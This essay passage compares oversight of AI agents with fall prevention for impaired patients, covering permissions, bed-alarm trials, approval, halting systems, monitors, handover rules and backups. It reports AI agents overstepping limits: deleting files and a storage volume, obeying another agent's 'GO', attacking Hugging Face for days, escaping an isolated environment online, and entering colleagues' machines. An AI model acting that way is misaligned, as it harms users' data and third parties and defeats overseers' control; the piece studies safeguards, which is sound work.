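An agent's permissions could also expand as it completes more tasks without doing damage. It might begin by only reading files, then edit copies, then change live files that someone can easily restore. But a short record is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that does damage in 1% of its tasks still has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without doing any. An agent would need to complete about 300 tasks without damage before we could be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%.

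Even a long track record is informative only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. The agent that deleted 48,218 files had completed ten related tasks successfully before it encountered a folder full of links. A new model should probably also start again with narrow permissions, just as a patient needs a new assessment after a second stroke.

Limits on agents have to be technical. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters did not stop Replit's agent. If the PocketOS token had allowed changes only to web addresses, as its owners intended, the agent's false belief about the storage volume would have been harmless.

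OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the same principle to whole models. It sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with models confined to isolated environments during research.

### Bed alarms

A bed alarm sounds when a patient starts to get up, whether or not the patient sees a need for help. In *Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls*, Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012) tested whether using more alarms prevents falls by randomly assigning 16 units of a Memphis hospital either to training and encouragement in using alarms or to usual care. According to the AAFP, an association of American family doctors, alarm use was then 64.41 days per 1,000 patient-days on the alarm units and 1.79 on the others.

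In a trial of hospital bed alarms, Shorr and colleagues found no significant effect on falls or on the use of physical restraints. The alarm units had 5.76 falls per 1,000 patient-days and the other units had 4.56, according to Consultant360's *Bed Alarms in Hospitalized Patients*. The AAFP notes that the trial was too small to detect the difference the researchers were looking for.

Later trials have been no more encouraging. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* describes a 2018 Cochrane review and a trial of wearable sensors, neither of which found a significant benefit. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) removed alarms from wards that already used them. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls*, Haines, Stephen and colleagues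 (2026) combined the results of 11 randomized studies.

| Source | Comparison | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorr and colleagues | Units encouraged to use alarms and usual care | 5.76 and 4.56 falls per 1,000 patient-days; no significant effect |
| Cochrane review | Alarms and no alarms (two trials) | Relative risk of falling 0.93 (0.38 to 2.24) |
| Wearable sensor trial | Sensors and no sensors | Odds ratio for falling 1.54 (0.91 to 2.61) |
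| Pu and colleagues | Removing alarms and keeping them | 0.90 more falls per 1,000 patient-days after removal (2.41 fewer to 4.21 more) |
| Haines and colleagues | Alarms and usual care (13 comparisons) | Ratio of fall rates 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) |

Before Pu and colleagues' trial, managers and clinicians from the hospitals agreed that alarms would justify their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days. The data narrowly ruled out an increase that large on wards that cut back on alarms, but not on wards told to stop using them, where falls could have risen by up to 3.68 per 1,000 patient-days. Several wards also missed their targets for alarm use, which would make any effect harder to detect.

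Haines and colleagues found that alarms looked more effective in studies without random assignment than in randomized studies. One reason may be that some researchers stopped collecting data after a few months with few falls. Falls were unusually rare at the end of the alarm period in studies that had not registered their plans in advance, but not in registered trials. In the randomized studies, alarms made no difference to the rate of falls with injuries.

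The evidence counts against routine use of alarms on every ward, but it is less informative about patients who are unaware of their paralysis. Even on Shorr and colleagues' alarm units, alarms were in use on only about 6% of patient-days. If the patients with alarms would otherwise have had a quarter of a ward's falls, and the alarms prevented 30% of those, the ward's total would drop by 7.5%, close to the 7% in the pooled estimate. A worthwhile benefit for a few patients could therefore be hard to detect in a ward's figures, though those figures are also consistent with no benefit.

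Alarms probably do little to prevent falls. Pu and colleagues cite an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond, which is much longer than a patient with a paralyzed leg takes to stand up and fall.

Prevention can work better when it starts before the patient moves. *Fall prevention in acute care hospitals* reports a randomized trial in which units using a fall prevention tool kit had 3.15 falls per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 4.18 on other units. The kit turned each patient's risk assessment into a specific plan, with a poster by the bed and a handout. It had no significant effect on injuries. It also relied partly on patients following advice, which patients unaware of their deficits may not do.

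### Approving and halting an agent's actions

A patient who sets off a bed alarm can keep getting up unless somebody arrives in time. An AI agent that needs approval has to wait until somebody agrees, so a slow response delays the work but doesn't allow the action.

Approval still fails if the approver shares the agent's false belief. If the PocketOS agent had asked for permission to delete a test volume, a busy developer might well have agreed. The request should include facts taken directly from the system, such as what the volume holds and which programs use it. Approval also has to come through a channel that other agents can't use. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent mistook another agent's "GO" for authorization.

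Halting an agent is more like answering a bed alarm. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from an isolated training environment and kept running for two and a half hours. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that connects all the company's research jobs that generate model output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop the models if it breaks down.

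The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Stopping by default is sensible, but a process could do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI has removed the human decision for the most clear-cut danger. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

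Halting is most useful in long incidents. It could have shortened the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which went on for days, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the September deletion took 103 seconds. The agents that made those deletions were also working for customers, whereas Control Room covers OpenAI's own research.

Stopping an agent's mistake depends on detecting it. OpenAI tested a monitoring system by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had previously taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one miss, the model logged into other live machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. A test on known cases also can't show how well a monitor would detect a new kind of mistake.

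### Handover rules

A system can estimate the agent's chance of success at each step and pass the decision to a person or a stronger model when the estimate falls below a threshold, so a person does not have to watch every step.

An influential early version was KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues published in 2023 for robots controlled by a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model lists possible next actions and scores each one. The researchers have already used example tasks to set a cut-off score that the correct action passes in, say, 85% of cases. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

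Shaikh derives the threshold from the costs. Let *b* be the estimated chance that a small model's answer will be right and *q* the chance that a larger model's answer would be. A wrong answer loses *L*, and handing over costs *γ*. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *b*)*L*, while handing over costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The small model should therefore hand over when

*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L*.

If *q* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.15 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 0.75. If the loss from a wrong answer is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 0.885.

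This formula applies once the small model has finished its work. Before then, waiting can bring useful evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of questions at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy. A cheaper rule that waited for more evidence reached 96.0%. But Shaikh assumed that waiting was harmless, as it is when a model is only writing an answer. An agent that changes live files may do damage while the evidence accumulates.

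Shaikh also tested a fixed threshold on 257 real programming tasks, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The system measured how uncertain the small model was about each piece of text it generated, instead of asking it how confident it was. It then used the results of other tasks to turn those measurements into an estimated chance of success.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tasks handed over |
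|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | None |
| Handover when the estimate fell below 50% | 74.7% | 37% |
| Larger model alone | 80.9% | All |

Handing over a random 37% of tasks would have solved about 69% of all tasks, fewer than the rule solved, so the estimates were useful. The rule solved 32 more tasks than the small model alone, out of a possible gain of 54 tasks that only the larger model could solve. Both models failed another 43 tasks, so no handover rule could have solved those.

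*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee. Its system stops a small model's reasoning once the choice of action has settled, then hands the step to a larger model if the small one is too uncertain about that action. To set the cut-offs for stopping and handing over in programming tasks, Farzaneh and Simeone tried 45 combinations on sample tasks and kept only those that passed statistical tests for both success and how often the system called the larger model.

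The guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the system would solve at least 69% of the programming tasks on average and hand over no more than 70% of them. A certified system could still fail almost a third of the time, and the guarantee holds only if new tasks are like the sample tasks. If no combination passes, the small model works alone. Farzaneh and Simeone call this default conservative because it never exceeds the limit on calls to the larger model, but where mistakes are dangerous, handing everything over would be safer.

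All these rules depend on signals from the model whose judgment is in doubt, so they can miss confident errors. KnowNo's robot does not ask for help if only one action passes the cut-off, even if that action is wrong. In Shaikh's programming test, failures usually looked more uncertain than successes, but the difference disappeared and briefly reversed partway through the work. He attributes this to wrong answers written with high confidence and right answers written with low confidence.

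Farzaneh and Simeone found that a model that keeps reasoning after settling on a poor action can become more confident in it, and so fail to hand over a task it would have handed over earlier. Changing the confidence threshold for handing over cannot solve this, so catching these errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a test result or a different model's judgment.

### Limiting the damage

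Measures that reduce the harm from a failed attempt work regardless of what the actor believes. In the earlier example, the agent was 99% confident but succeeded 22% of the time, and its expected result was −7.58 when success scored 1 and failure scored −10. If a safeguard limits the loss from failure to 1, the agent will still make the attempt, but the expected result improves to 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56.

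Hip protectors, padded shields worn over the hips, are one safeguard that does not rely on patients assessing their own risk. A 2014 Cochrane review estimated that offering them in nursing and residential care reduced hip fractures by about 18%, although the confidence interval ranged from a 33% reduction to no reduction. Many people stop wearing them, and those who do not believe they will fall have little reason to continue.

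Changes to a building don't need the same cooperation. In a randomized trial in New Zealand, Keall and colleagues (2015) found that handrails, better lighting and slip-resistant surfaces reduced injuries from falls at home by about 26%. In a Canadian care home, Mackey and colleagues (2019) found that softer floors did not reduce serious injuries. None of this research was specifically about people with anosognosia. Pu and colleagues note that there is very little evidence for most other precautions on hospital wards, such as low beds and floor mats.

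Backups are the equivalent safeguard for agents, but they have to be out of the agent's reach, like the separate copies that saved PocketOS's database. A delay before deletion becomes permanent also helps, but only if it applies to every way an agent could delete data, and Railway's delay did not.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as an agent publishing private data or breaking into another company. For these, it is better to withhold access or require approval.

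### The costs of overprotection

Restrictions can harm the people they protect. Camilleri and Whitehead cite a systematic review that linked giving up driving to depression, isolation, physical and mental decline, and admission to care homes. Some of these people probably stopped driving because they were already declining, but losing the car could also have made things worse. Only about 3% of older people in the United States use public transport.

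Alarms can discourage the movement that patients need to recover. For *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (2023), Considine, Berry and colleagues interviewed 12 nurses on a Melbourne ward where patients were preparing to go home. Some patients could not turn over in bed without setting off an alarm. The noise frightened confused patients, and nurses thought this made them more likely to fall. Nurses also said patients had to practice without an alarm because they would not have one at home. In Pu and colleagues' trial, patients reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often on wards told to stop using them.

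People also stop responding to frequent alarms. Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms* reports that Shorr and colleagues blamed their disappointing result on this fatigue. A nurse in Considine and colleagues' study estimated that about 80% of alarms sounded when patients were not getting up. Nurses and patients sometimes switched the alarms off. Other nurses described having to choose between answering an alarm and staying with an undressed or unsteady patient in the bathroom.

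Approving an agent's actions can become just as routine. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 would do damage. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will work for an hour and 40 minutes a day and see a dangerous request about once a week. Most people would soon start approving requests without reading them, or let the agent run unsupervised, as the developer did before the July deletion. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and there were five a day, the review would take less than three minutes.

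Helpers can also become overloaded when many requests arrive together. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut in December 2025 knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

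The cars asked for help with something they could usually do, so the problem was not unawareness of a limitation. Because the requests all had the same cause, they arrived at once. In Shaikh's formula, a longer queue raises *γ*, the penalty for handing over. If *γ* rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the earlier example, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so a car with 60% confidence should now decide for itself. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the burden on remote workers but makes safety depend more on the car's own judgment.
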